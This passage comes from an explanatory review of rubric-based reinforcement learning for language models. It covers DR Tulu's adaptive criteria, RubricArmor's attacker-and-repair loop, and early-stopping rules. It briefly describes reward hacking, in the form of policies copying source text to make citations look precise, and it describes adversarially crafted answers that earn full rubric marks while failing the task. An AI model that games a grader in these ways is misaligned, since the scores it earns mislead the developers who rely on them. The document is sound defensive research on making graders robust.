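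*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a similar method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and writes long reports with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes a fixed set of criteria. During training, it reads all the rollouts for a prompt and adds criteria that reward overlooked strengths or penalize bad habits, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look precise. The added criteria raised the average score by up to 2 points over the fixed ones.

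To keep the rubric short, the method discards added criteria that give every rollout the same mark and keeps those whose marks vary most. But marks on a wrong criterion can also vary widely. If half the rollouts state 100 °C, the marks for "States 100 °C" have the largest possible spread, so the method would keep that criterion ahead of a sound one that most rollouts meet. Yang and colleagues tested a related method that gives more weight to criteria with more varied marks. It finished 1.2 points below ordinary training in medicine, also in a single run.

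### Does the same author repeat its blind spots?

None of these experiments isolates the single-author case. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, people wrote the original rubrics and o3-mini extended them, so part of the gain may come from having a second author. *DR Tulu* is a closer test, because GPT-4.1 revised its own criteria. Shao and colleagues also tried using Qwen3-8B, the model they had trained the policy from, as both judge and rubric author. The average score rose by 4.4 points after 1,000 steps, compared with 5.7 when GPT models filled those roles. An author that probably shares many of the policy's blind spots can still write useful criteria.

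A single author's ability to correct the rubric during training probably depends on getting new information. An author who forgot the cooking time may add it after reading a rollout that mentions it. An author who thinks water boils at 100 °C everywhere may well reward the wrong answers when some rollouts say 90 °C and others say 100 °C. If every rollout includes the false claim about salt, comparing them won't reveal the error.

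Searching for information could let the rubric author correct a factual error that reading rollouts would leave in place. Shao and colleagues trained for 500 steps on different kinds of fixed rubrics. The average score was 54.7 before training, 55.6 with criteria that GPT-4.1 wrote from memory, and 56.7 with criteria it wrote after a search. The difference is small, but search is the only remedy here that gives the author facts from outside the models.

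### Attacking the rubric before training

Comparing rollouts exposes only faults that the policy already shows. In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for faults in advance by trying to write bad answers that earn full marks. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia, and the rubric checks only the name. The repaired rubric adds the missing factual check. In the other, a criterion asks for a definition of convergence without saying what the term means, so a wrong definition passes. The repaired criterion includes the meaning.

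The method, RubricArmor, repeats the following steps for up to seven rounds and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change:

1. An attacker writes a response that should pass every criterion but fail the task, and describes the defect.
2. The grading judge checks that the response really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the defect is real and serious.
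4. A repair model makes the smallest change that would catch the defect.
5. The grading judge confirms that the response now loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other valid requirements survive.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs. On average, repaired rubrics ranked the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for unrepaired ones. The number of criteria hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria. When the attacker only described possible defects, without writing a response to prove them, the average was 71.7%. On a set of hard chat questions, repairs based on these unproven defects lowered the figure from 74.7% to 69.1%.

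They then wrote rubrics for 2,000 chat prompts and used them to train three small models. RubricArmor had the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. These are the scores on BiGGen-Bench, where the strongest competing method for all three models was the one from *Chasing the Tail*, which revises rubrics after reading sample answers.

| Model | Untrained | Unrepaired rubrics | *Chasing the Tail* | RubricArmor |
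|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.18 | 63.41 | 64.39 | 65.21 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.11 | 68.83 | 71.62 | 72.05 |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.49 | 77.26 | 78.03 | 78.67 |

RubricArmor led the rival by less than a point each time, though it led the unrepaired rubrics by more.

The search suits omissions and vague thresholds, as the two examples show. It can also catch a wrong criterion, because a complete answer that says 100 °C passes the flawed boiling rubric but fails the task, and the repair model's instructions allow it to correct false requirements. But the author, attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer are all the same model. If that model has learned the wrong boiling point, the attacker won't flag 100 °C as a defect and the quality judge won't confirm it as one. The researchers acknowledge that the quality judge's errors can pass into the rubric.

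The attack also searches only for bad answers that pass, so it would miss a needless requirement, such as the cooking time, that makes good answers fail. It doesn't test the weights either, because RubricArmor counts every criterion equally.

### Stopping before the decline

The simplest remedy is to stop training before the policy gets worse. In the Rubric Dropout experiments, the 8-billion-parameter science model trained without dropout peaked at 67.5, while the model trained with half the criteria dropped averaged 57.4 late in training. Stopping the run without dropout at its peak would therefore have gained more than dropout did. In medicine, the peak was 31.2 and the late average with dropout was 30.1. Picking the peak afterwards overstates the benefit slightly, because chance raises some scores, but chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap in science.

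The training score can't show when to stop training. In medicine, the stronger judge's score peaked around step 240, while the training judge's score on the same responses kept rising to 72%. A stronger judge using the same rubric would expose the training judge's errors but not the rubric author's, so the signal to stop has to come from outside the rubric.

A trusted benchmark can supply that signal. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about images, saved a copy every 100 steps, and kept the copy with the best average score across 15 public benchmarks. They reported results on those same benchmarks, which slightly inflates the scores. A developer can avoid this by choosing the stopping point on one set of prompts and measuring the final model on another.

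Without a trusted benchmark, a developer can ask a strong judge to compare responses without any rubric. Every 20 or 50 steps, the judge would compare the current policy with the best earlier copy on, say, 200 held-out prompts. Comparing it only with the previous copy could miss a slow decline, because each drop might be too small to notice. If the two copies were equally good, the current policy's win rate would typically differ from 50% by about 3.5 points by chance, so a rate below 43% would be a fairly clear reason to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues used rubric-free comparisons to diagnose their runs, but nobody appears to have tested them as a stopping rule.

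The choice of judge could determine whether a developer stops training early. In the ProRubric study, two strong judges disagreed about the science model, and one's results would have supported stopping early while the other's would have supported continuing. A developer could use several judges and have people compare a sample of responses when the judges disagree.

Stopping early limits the harm from all three kinds of author error but corrects none of them, and it works only for errors that affect many prompts. If an author habitually rewards padding, the policy's answers to held-out questions will get longer, and the comparison can detect this. A wrong boiling point in one rubric may teach the policy one wrong answer, which 200 other questions are unlikely to reveal.
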